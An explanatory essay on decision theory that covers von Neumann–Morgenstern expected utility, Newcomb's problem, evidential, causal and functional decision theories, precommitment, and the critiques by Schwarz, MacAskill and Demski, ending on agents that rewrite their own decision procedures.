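# Logical decision theories, precommitment and expected-utility maximisation

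## Expected utility, Newcomb's problem and precommitment

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, so long as it has beliefs and preferences and can act on them. The orthodox answer is that the agent should maximise expected utility, an idea that took its modern form in a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, weights the numbers by the outcomes' probabilities under each option, and takes the option with the highest average.

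Logical decision theories keep this averaging but change what the agent takes itself to be choosing. They start from situations in which someone else predicts the agent's choice or reasons exactly as the agent does. The agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) set out two other versions. Such agents often act as though they had bound themselves beforehand, and sometimes pass up an act that would plainly give a better result at the moment of acting. Whether they still maximise expected utility depends a good deal on what one means by the phrase.

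### Lotteries and the four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the entry on expected utility, describes a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If she takes an umbrella, she stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 to her. If she leaves it, she gets 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep their order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to determine her choice. The sizes of the gaps between their utilities also matter, and something has to fix those sizes.

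Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, to measure how much more someone prefers one outcome to another. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a place for a holiday. We can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which uses this example, she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is then 3/4.

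This procedure presupposes that she values a lottery at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that from four conditions on preference. A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them, and {A, p; C, 1 − p} is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, states the conditions as follows.

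- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which B ∼ {A, p; C, 1 − p}.
- Independence: for any A, B and C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when {A, p; C, 1 − p} ≽ {B, p; C, 1 − p}.

The theorem is that an agent whose preferences meet all four has a utility function u such that it weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility, where

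EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

for a lottery L that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation: one may move its zero and change its unit, as in going from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but nothing else.

Under the theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms is an expected-utility maximiser, even if it has never calculated an expected utility. Anyone who denies that rational agents must maximise expected utility therefore has to reject at least one of the axioms. Some doubt completeness, because it is not clear that a rational agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. But the debate about agents that bind themselves in advance is mostly about independence.

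A small case shows what independence requires. An agent prefers A, $40 for certain, to B, a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Now let it choose between A and B before somebody rolls a ten-sided die. On a 1 or a 2 the agent gets what it chose, and on any other number it gets $10 regardless. Choosing A now means a 20% chance of $40 and an 80% chance of $10. Choosing B means a 10% chance of $100, a 10% chance of nothing and the same 80% chance of $10. An agent that satisfies independence must still choose A. In terms of utility, the difference between the two mixtures is

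0.2 × [u($40) − ½u($100) − ½u($0)]

and u($10) has dropped out, because it appears equally on both sides. What remains is a fifth of the original difference, with the same sign. The intuition behind the axiom is that a branch which comes out the same either way cannot be a reason for choosing one way or the other. Plenty of people violate it all the same, most famously on a set of gambles that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

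Outside casinos, agents are not told the probabilities of outcomes. Leonard Savage's 1954 version therefore derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences among acts. It replaces independence with the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same results whenever some event does not occur, the agent's preference between them should depend only on their results when it does occur.

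### Newcomb's problem

An agent that satisfies the axioms still has to work out which lottery each of its acts amounts to. Usually, knowing the facts is enough. The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the lottery. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

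A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. She has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
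|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But people who take both boxes nearly always find themselves in the right-hand column.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the outcomes to be expected given the news that the agent has done them. For an act a and the possible states of the world s, its formula uses ordinary conditional probability:

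EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(a & s)

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume, and dollars stand for utility, then one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected utility of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the evidential agent takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the outcomes they are expected to cause. Robert Stalnaker suggested the change of formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972:

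EU(a) = Σ P(a > s) · U(a & s)

Here a > s is the conditional "if the agent were to do a, s would obtain". The predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice doesn't affect whether the million is there. If x is the probability that it is there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × x. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every x, so the causal agent takes both boxes.

Causal decision theorists also write the formula in several other ways, which all give the same answer in this case. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version based on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which replaces P(s | a) with P(s | do(a)). To compute it, the agent sets the act in its model of the world, cuts the act's links to its causes, and updates only what is causally downstream of the act, which does not include the contents of the box.

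The two formulas usually give the same answer, because an act is usually evidence only for what it causes. They give different answers when an act correlates with a good or bad state that it does not cause. Such correlations can arise from a reliable predictor or from another person who thinks exactly as the agent does.

One-boxers say that they end up with the money. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard causal reply that someone who predicts behaviour well and pays well for irrationality will make irrational people rich, but their wealth does not make them rational. Neither side has persuaded the other, and in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

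### Precommitment

The two camps disagree less if the agent learns of the problem before the prediction is made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist can then accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, while still holding that one-boxing itself is irrational. Cultivating the disposition causes the predictor to fill the box, but once the box is filled, taking only that box just forgoes $1,000.

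A precommitment is a step by which an agent now fixes a choice that it would otherwise make later. It can take three forms.

Outside binding changes the agent's circumstances. Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens and still get home, has his crew tie him to the mast. Verbeek reports that the social theorist Jon Elster defined commitment in this sense, as acting now to remove some of the options the agent would otherwise have later. Elster thought nothing weaker would work. On his view, to prefer one thing to another is simply to choose it when offered both, so nobody can be relied on to act against a preference.

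An agent that relies on resolve keeps all its options open, but when the time comes it acts on its earlier decision without reconsidering. Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved a capacity for sticking to diets, so that they automatically follow through once they have made a resolution. Resolve is attractive because it requires no resources, whereas ropes and contracts usually do. But it is unclear whether anyone has this capacity, and Elster's objection applies fully here.

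A self-modifying agent rewrites its own decision procedure. Yudkowsky's example is a program with access to its source code, which replaces its rule for choosing with a copy that differs on one kind of problem. After the rewrite, the agent isn't tempted to choose otherwise, because the old procedure no longer exists.

Agents have two different motives for precommitting. The familiar one is that they expect to change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever the time to save comes, prefers one more small indulgence. She lacks dynamic consistency because she does not stick to the plan she judged best at the start. Even a resolution that nobody else knew about would solve her problem, if she could keep it.

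The other motive is to influence someone who is trying to predict the choice. It can arise without any change of mind. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen, in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. The payoffs below are McClennen's, with the first player's listed first, but the names of the moves are new.

| | Second player honours | Second player exploits |
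|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First player guards | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the first player has done, the second gains by exploiting. The first player can foresee this and guards, so both get 2, when the first could have had 4 and the second 3. The second player would therefore accept a reduction from 3 to 2.8 to rule out exploiting in advance. The second player's preference between outcomes never reverses. But a silent resolution to honour might leave the second player worse off, because a first player who does not know of it will still guard, and the second player, honouring regardless, gets 1 instead of 2. This difficulty does not arise in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor is assumed to foresee a private resolution as easily as a public contract.

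### Ranking acts and ranking policies

The same game shows that "maximise expected utility" can mean two things. One is act-level maximisation, in which an agent chooses each act by its expected utility given everything it has observed so far. After seeing the first player trust, a second player who maximises this way exploits, because exploiting yields 4 rather than 3. EDT and CDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares write them, are both act-level theories, because the agent conditions on its observations and then ranks the acts still open to it.

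Policy-level maximisation means choosing one complete plan, from observations to acts, by its expected utility under the beliefs the agent held before observing anything. Suppose the first player can foresee the second player's whole plan. If the plan is "exploit in any case", the first player guards and the second gets 2. If the plan is "honour trust, but exploit a player who guards", the first player trusts, because trusting yields 4 and guarding yields 2, and the second gets 3. The conditional plan is better for the second player, but carrying it out means accepting 3 when exploiting the first player's trust would yield 4.

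For most purposes the distinction makes no difference. Write π for a policy, o for an observation and π(o) for the act that the policy prescribes after o. The expected utility of the policy is

EU(π) = Σ P(o) · EU(π(o) given o)

The agent can maximise this sum by maximising each term separately if neither the probability of an observation nor the payoffs that follow it depend on what the policy prescribes for other observations or on others' predictions of the policy. The best policy then consists of the best act for each observation. This condition fails in McClennen's game, because the probability of observing that the first player trusts depends on how the agent plans to respond.

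Act-level maximisation goes with separability, the principle that an agent at any point chooses only by what can still happen from there. Under the alternative, McClennen's resolute choice, the agent adopts the plan that is best overall and carries it out without re-evaluating it. The choice between them matters for the axioms of expected utility as well as for games. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, takes separability as a premise when he defends the independence axiom with sequences of trades in which violators pay for what they could have kept for free.

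### Three things "converge" can mean

A claim that agents converge on expected-utility maximisation may refer to any of three processes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

On this reading, an agent that could choose its own decision procedure would pick one that maximises expected utility and then want no further changes. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not replace its decision procedure given the chance. Claims about reflective stability require an argument about what an agent would choose by its current standards. In 2010 Yudkowsky knew of no formal framework for comparing the expected utilities of whole decision algorithms, so he argued from particular problems.

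Or the agent may keep its procedure while its behaviour over many gambles comes to resemble a maximiser's. If the agent that preferred $40 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing had to decide a thousand such choices together, it could well take the tosses without becoming less cautious, because they would almost certainly pay close to $50,000 in total, against a sure $40,000. The relevant evidence is mathematical and consists of how the total behaves as the number of gambles grows and what the agent's preferences over totals are.

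Selection and training shape agents from outside. Traders who choose badly go bankrupt, and a training process adjusts a program towards whatever scored well. The survivors might all be maximisers even if none of them ever preferred to be one, and finding out requires studying populations and trained systems. The kind of maximiser also matters. In McClennen's game, if first players can foresee second players' plans, second players who honour trust earn 3 a round and habitual exploiters earn 2. If first players cannot foresee those plans, the exploiters do better every time.

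## How a choice rule uses logical dependence

CDT and EDT average utilities in the same way but differ over which correlations an agent should keep when it imagines acting differently. EDT keeps all of them, and CDT keeps only those between the act and its effects. Logical decision theories keep the causal correlations and those between events that depend on the output of the same computation.

Yudkowsky illustrates the addition with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. An engineer has checked every transistor in both machines but has not done the multiplication. She knows only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and gives each number a 50% chance of appearing on each calculator. Yet she would not bet ten cents to win $100 that the first number will appear in Mongolia and the second on Neptune, even though no signal can pass between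 the machines in time.

An ordinary causal diagram cannot represent the engineer's beliefs. In such a diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and two events become independent once all their common causes are known. The engineer already knows all the physical causes the calculators share. The diagram therefore treats the screens as separate coin tosses and gives a 25% chance that both show 669,186, when she should give 50%. To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents the engineer's uncertainty about arithmetic, which acts like a hidden common cause in her reasoning, though he does not claim that numbers physically affect the calculators.

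The two screens are logically dependent. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and count causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something different if the calculator had shown something different. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

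### From timeless diagrams to a formula

A timeless decision diagram is a causal diagram that also has a node for the output of the agent's own decision process. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. experimenters copy him and put the copy through Newcomb's problem, and they fill the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. One arrow runs from the node to the copy's choice, which affects the contents of the box, and another runs from the node to Andy's choice. Under TDT, the agent calculates the world's expected utility given each possible output of the node and returns the output for which it is highest. Yudkowsky described this procedure in words and put off a formal version.

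A predictor need not run an exact copy of Andy's computation and might instead reach his answer by a shortcut. A schoolboy as clever as Gauss, for example, can see that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one. To model a predictor who is sometimes wrong, Yudkowsky drew an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attached an error rate to it. He admitted that this was somewhat ad hoc.

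FDT generalises the diagram. Its node stands for the value of a mathematical function, and everything that depends on that value lies downstream of the node, whether it is a copy, a predictor's mental model or an unrelated machine that computes the same thing. The agent has probabilities P and a graph G of what depends on what. It sets the node to one of the available acts, recomputes everything downstream, leaves the rest alone and calculates the expected utility. It does the same for every other act and then performs the best one. With x for what the agent has observed and V for the utility of the outcome, Yudkowsky and Soares write the two theories like this:

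CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The main difference is which term the agent sets. ACT is a physical event, the movement of this agent's body, so setting it changes only what the movement causes. FDT(P, G, x) is the value of a function, and both the movement and the predictor's forecast depend on it. The observation x is also now an input to the function instead of something the agent conditions on, which matters when the agent can see the predictor's decision before choosing.

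The graph contains a node for the output of the very calculation that uses the graph. This circularity is harmless, because the agent needs only a name for the value, not the value itself, and a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. Constructing the graph is a more serious difficulty. Pearl explained how to discover causal structure by observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for discovering what depends on the value of a function. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given and call its construction perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

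### Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor

A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled the opaque box with probability 0.99 if the function returns "one box" and 0.01 if it returns "two boxes". An FDT agent therefore values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, the same figures EDT reaches by conditioning on the act. A causal agent uses the same probability of a full box for both acts, so it values two-boxing $1,000 more.

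The disagreement is about how far the probability of a full box moves between the two imagined choices. Let p₁ be that probability when the agent imagines one-boxing and p₂ when it imagines two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected utility if

(p₁ − p₂) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

or in other words if the difference is more than 0.001. For the 99% predictor it is 0.98, and under CDT it is always zero. With prizes like these, FDT would favour one-boxing even if the predictor were right only 51% of the time.

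An FDT agent can follow this reasoning, foresee that it will take one box and conclude that the box is almost certainly full. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that it still doesn't take both because, to imagine doing so, it must imagine the function returning "two boxes". In that imagined world the predictor, who was forecasting the same function, has probably left the box empty. The agent doesn't need to believe that its choice sends a signal into the past.

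Yudkowsky also criticises how a causal agent forms its expectations. Bob, a causal decision theorist, watches a thousand players and learns to infer the contents of the opaque box from each player's choice. On his own turn, he treats his choice as unconnected with the box's contents. Suppose he knows only that the predictor filled the box on 63 of the last 100 occasions, and a third button takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. Bob expects to profit from the bet, so he presses the third button and almost certainly loses his $100. Yudkowsky grants that Bob would avoid this if he already knew what he was going to choose. The example is therefore a stronger objection to a causal agent with poor self-knowledge than to the causal formula.

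### Solomon's problem

The logical theories give the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's problem but the same answer as CDT in Solomon's problem. In Yudkowsky's version of Solomon's problem, about 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with about 10% of people who don't. The correlation exists because a gene causes both the abscesses and a tendency to chew gum. Chewing gum actually protects against abscesses.

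| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

An evidential agent that doesn't know whether it has the gene treats chewing as bad news and abstains. A causal agent holds the probability of having the gene fixed, and it chews because gum lowers its risk of death whatever that probability is. If the probability is one half, for example, the risk is 48.5% with gum and 55% without.

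A TDT agent also chews. Yudkowsky noticed that if everyone reasoned causally, everyone would start chewing as soon as the figures came out, and chewing would no longer be evidence of anything. To keep the correlation, he supposes that people without the gene run a decision process that avoids gum, and people with it run another that chews. The gene determines which process a person runs but doesn't affect what either process outputs, just as buying a calculator doesn't change the product of 678 and 987. When an agent with the gene imagines its process returning "no gum", it imagines everyone with the gene giving up gum, still having the gene and dying more often than if they chewed.

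Yudkowsky and Soares give the same verdict on a variant in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but they advise philosophers to abandon that variant because the agent must be ignorant of her own desires. Evidential theorists can reply that an agent who notices a craving to smoke already has evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a cleaner case against EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If an evidential agent believes that she almost always takes the $1, she will regard taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her, so she will keep taking the $1. An FDT agent takes the $100, because the rays do not depend on what her decision function returns.

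### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

An agent and her exact copy sit in separate rooms and cannot influence each other. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

Let c be the probability that the copy cooperates. A causal agent values cooperating at c × $1,000,000 and defecting at c × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy in place of the predictor, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. An FDT agent chooses the output of the function that both players run. It compares $1,000,000 if the output is "cooperate" with $1,000 if it is "defect", so it cooperates, even if it doesn't care about the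 copy's winnings.

Against a player whose choice doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, however, FDT and CDT give the same expected utilities, so an FDT agent and a CDT agent both defect.

### Maximisation as a premise

Expected-utility maximisation is built into the FDT formula, so none of these cases shows that agents come to maximise expected utility by taking account of logical dependence. EDT, CDT and FDT disagree only about which lottery each option amounts to. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise class all three as expected-utility theories, citing a representation theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1999. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it derives maximisation from axioms, but it leaves open how the agent works out what would follow from an act. Even if FDT fits the theorem, that gives someone who doubts the axioms no new reason to accept them.

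Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT meets the requirements of Joyce's theorem. The theorem requires an agent that supposes it performs an act to regard that act as done. Schwarz points out that FDT can break this requirement. Suppose that blackmailers rarely threaten people they expect to refuse to pay. If a blackmailed agent supposes that its function returns "refuse", it must also suppose that there was probably no threat, and so nothing to refuse. The theorem also requires the agent's probabilities to remain coherent under the supposition, and it is doubtful that they do.

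### Supposing that a function returns something else

A deterministic function has one value for each input. If FDT returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, it can no more return "two boxes" there than 6,288 + 1,048 can equal something other than 7,336. Yet the agent has to work out what would follow if FDT returned "two boxes". Philosophers call this kind of conditional, whose antecedent is impossible, a counterpossible.

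According to Schwarz, there are no good models of how to suppose something impossible. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also hold a million dollars. If the agent instead keeps believing the axioms of arithmetic while denying one of their consequences, its degrees of belief are no longer classical probabilities.

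Schwarz also asks what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines FDT returning a different output for one decision problem. If FDT's outputs for other problems change too, the agent may choose an act in this problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers the nearest world in which a piece of arithmetic is false. Because the laws of nature depend on mathematics, he expects that world to have no atoms or electrons and nothing of value. Comparing such worlds would not help an agent decide which boxes to take.

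Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about logical impossibilities, but they regard the problem as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also has a narrower task, because it mainly needs to know how predictions of its choice would change. Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that all but one of the worlds an agent considers are logically impossible, but that the agent doesn't know which until it has decided.

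This defence works while the agent is uncertain, but it is much weaker once the agent has proved what it will do, as a program with access to its own source code might. Similarly, once mathematicians have proved a conjecture, they stop asking what would follow if it were false, except to teach the proof.

To avoid this problem, the agent could ask what would happen if it used some other decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected this approach. The predictor is forecasting the function the agent actually has, so the agent would need to imagine her forecasting as if that function behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition. Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose instead that it is the kind of agent who takes one box. That is an ordinary claim, true of some possible agents and false of others, and he sees no reason why the theory should avoid it. This supposition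 would handle a predictor who studied the agent's character, but with a distant copy, the agent would still need some reason to think that what it supposes about itself holds for the copy too.

In a comment on Schwarz's post, a reader quotes a bolder reply from Soares, that "*all* decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions". On this view, a programmer makes an algorithm compare acts and output the best one so that it would be contradictory for it to output a worse one. This explains why impossible alternatives might be a normal part of choosing, but not how the agent can work out what would happen in them.

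Defenders of FDT also argue that CDT has the same problem. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent imagines its act changing while the prediction stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048. Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine this. He says that when they consider taking one box, they consider a world where the agent's decision function returns "one box". The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) similarly argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that CDT does not hold fixed the initial conditions that led to the act, so the agent never has to imagine those conditions determining one act while it performs another.

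The critics have the stronger argument, though the case of exact copies is closer. A causal agent can consistently imagine cooperating while its copy defects. This seems to give one function two values, but the agent can suppose that its own machinery malfunctions or that something intervenes and presses the other button, which is unlikely but not contradictory. Yudkowsky himself has a causal theorist give a similar reply. An FDT agent cannot use this reply, because it varies the value of the function itself.

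Abram Demski, who considers himself a functional decision theorist, replied to MacAskill point by point in the comments on his essay. He thinks logical induction largely answers the worry about incoherent probabilities. Logical induction assigns probability-like numbers to mathematical claims without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. So far, though, it has yielded conditionals closer to EDT's than to the ones FDT needs. Demski also points to a simplified model in which a deterministic agent works out what is possible for it from what it can and cannot prove. He concedes that the difficulty would seem damning if any rival theory could avoid it, but he believes none can. His reason is that physics is mathematics, so CDT's suppositions about physical events are mathematical too, though he says he doesn't expect others to agree readily.

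### When two processes run the same function

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, an FDT agent would need to know which things in the world depend on its decision function. MacAskill doubts that there is always an answer. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the minus sign means what it means here, the foreign machine computes the negative of our answer. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two machines run the same algorithm. On his view, the physical processes in the machines don't settle which algorithm the foreign one runs, because that depends on how people interpret its symbols. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and hence how many boxes an FDT agent should take, would then depend on an arbitrary choice of how to read the predictor's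 symbols.

Most criteria for when a physical process performs a given computation make the problem worse, because they allow one process to perform a great many computations at once. For example, part of the American economy might happen to match the structure of the agent's decision function, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

Demski agrees that a good account must rule this out. He is willing to rely on facts about which computations are running because he thinks we need them anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. He also suggests that the dependences might be partly subjective, as many people take probabilities to be. This would let an agent act on FDT, but two well-informed FDT agents might then disagree about what to do in the same problem, and nothing would settle which was right.

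MacAskill imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take two, and the predictor looks only at nationality. The predictor isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent should apparently treat the correlation as a coincidence and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors would be like this. If so, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

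Demski accepts that the agent should perhaps take both boxes in some of these cases, but in others there may be a weak dependence. Perhaps 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that shaped how they approach such choices. If the agent is one of them, imagining a different decision means imagining that the others decide differently too, which may or may not change what the predictor expects of Scots. With the standard prizes, taking one box is the better choice if it raises the probability of a full box by even slightly more than 0.1 percentage points.

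MacAskill also objects to FDT's sharp line between predictors and mere causes. Suppose that a physical process makes people take one box and puts money in it, with no predictor involved. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose that a person observes the process, infers who will take one box and puts in the money herself. The agent presumably takes one box. If we replace this person with ever cruder observers until only the process is left, a tiny physical change must at some point reverse FDT's recommendation. Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has such tipping points, because it ranks an option worth 0.999 below one worth 1. The inequality for Newcomb's problem supports his reply, provided that p₁ − p₂ shrinks gradually as the observer gets cruder. But nobody has shown how to measure p₁ − p₂ for an observer who barely understands what she is doing.

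In a case that Schwarz calls Procreation, FDT treats too much as depending on the agent's choice. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT returned "no children", he would probably never have been born, so as an FDT agent he has children and is miserable. A causal agent in his position remains childless and has a much better life. The man's choice has no effect on whether he was born, and his birth enters the FDT calculation only because he and his father used the same function.

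Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT is too underspecified to give any real recommendations. Demski says the vagueness was partly deliberate, since he understands FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories. He points to UDT as a more concrete member.

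## What a causal agent gains by precommitting, and what it rewrites itself into

A causal agent can get some of FDT's benefits without a theory of impossible suppositions if it commits itself before the predictor examines it.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent bound to take one box can expect $990,000, and an unbound causal agent $11,000. Before the prediction, a causal agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a device that forces it to take one box. Once the contents of the box are settled, it would pay up to $1,000 to get rid of the device. Causal theorists and their critics agree about both payments but disagree about whether anything is wrong with an agent that would make them.

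### The charge of dynamic inconsistency

Yudkowsky starts from McClennen's game, in which the second player would give up 0.2 of its payoff to make itself unable to exploit a first player who trusts it. McClennen blamed the second player for the poor result when it can't bind itself this way, since the first player would gladly trust anyone who was going to honour the trust. His remedy was for the second player to resolve to honour it, which secures the trust without the 0.2 loss. Yudkowsky thinks it would be better still for the agent to have a decision rule that selects the same act whether applied early or late, so that it doesn't need resolve. By that standard CDT looks dynamically inconsistent, since a causal agent facing Newcomb's problem looks for ways to bind itself.

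The causal theorist can reply that this agent never changes its mind, unlike someone whose preferences reverse partway through a game. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose such a person gets to play only if a hundred-sided die shows 34 or less, and a switch determines whether she then receives the sure $2,400 or the 33/34 gamble. Before the roll, she pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If she is still in the game after the roll, she pays another penny to set it back. Because her preference reversed, she has spent two cents to return the switch to where it started.

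A causal agent in Newcomb's problem prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing, throughout the day. It binds itself in the morning because doing so then also causes the box to be filled. By the afternoon, taking one box no longer has that effect. McClennen's second player is in the same position.

Yudkowsky answers with a test for when this excuse counts. A problem is time-invariant if the outcome of performing a given act at a given time doesn't depend on when the agent decided to do it. McClennen's game may fail the test, since the first player might miss a silent resolution. Newcomb's problem passes, so an agent that pays to decide early gets the same outcome that agents who decide late get for free.

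The causal theorist will object that only the early decider causes the million to be there. Yudkowsky devised a problem, Newcomb's Soda, in which an evidential agent would have to make the same kind of objection. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. The chocolate soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda produces one for vanilla. The subject, who doesn't know which soda she drank, then chooses an ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda gets $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

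| Expected value under EDT | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Deciding at the ice cream | $900,000 | $101,000 |

An evidential agent choosing between the ice creams takes chocolate, because that choice is strong evidence that it drank the favourable soda. A resolution made before drinking gives no evidence about the soda, so at that point the agent would pay up to $1,000 to commit itself to vanilla. But a subject who eats vanilla gets the same amount whether she decided in advance or on the spot.

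The evidential agent can argue that the early and late decisions differ in news value, just as the causal agent argues that they differ in their effects. Yudkowsky thinks that if we reject one argument, we should reject the other. He also put both problems to four friends who had not heard of them. Three took one box, and all four ended up choosing vanilla. Four people are too few to prove much, but their answers illustrate that someone can take one box without following EDT.

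The parallel does not settle the matter, because a causal theorist can consistently reject the evidential plea and keep her own. She believes that effects are relevant to choice and news is not. Judging sameness by outcomes alone already means siding with the one-boxers. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not yet made the case for doing so and moved on to a broader charge.

### Wanting a different algorithm

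The broader charge is that CDT is not reflectively stable, and nobody disputes this in Newcomb's problem. With an infallible predictor, a causal agent that can edit its code in advance expects $1,000 if it leaves the code alone and $1,000,000 if it adds an exception for this problem.

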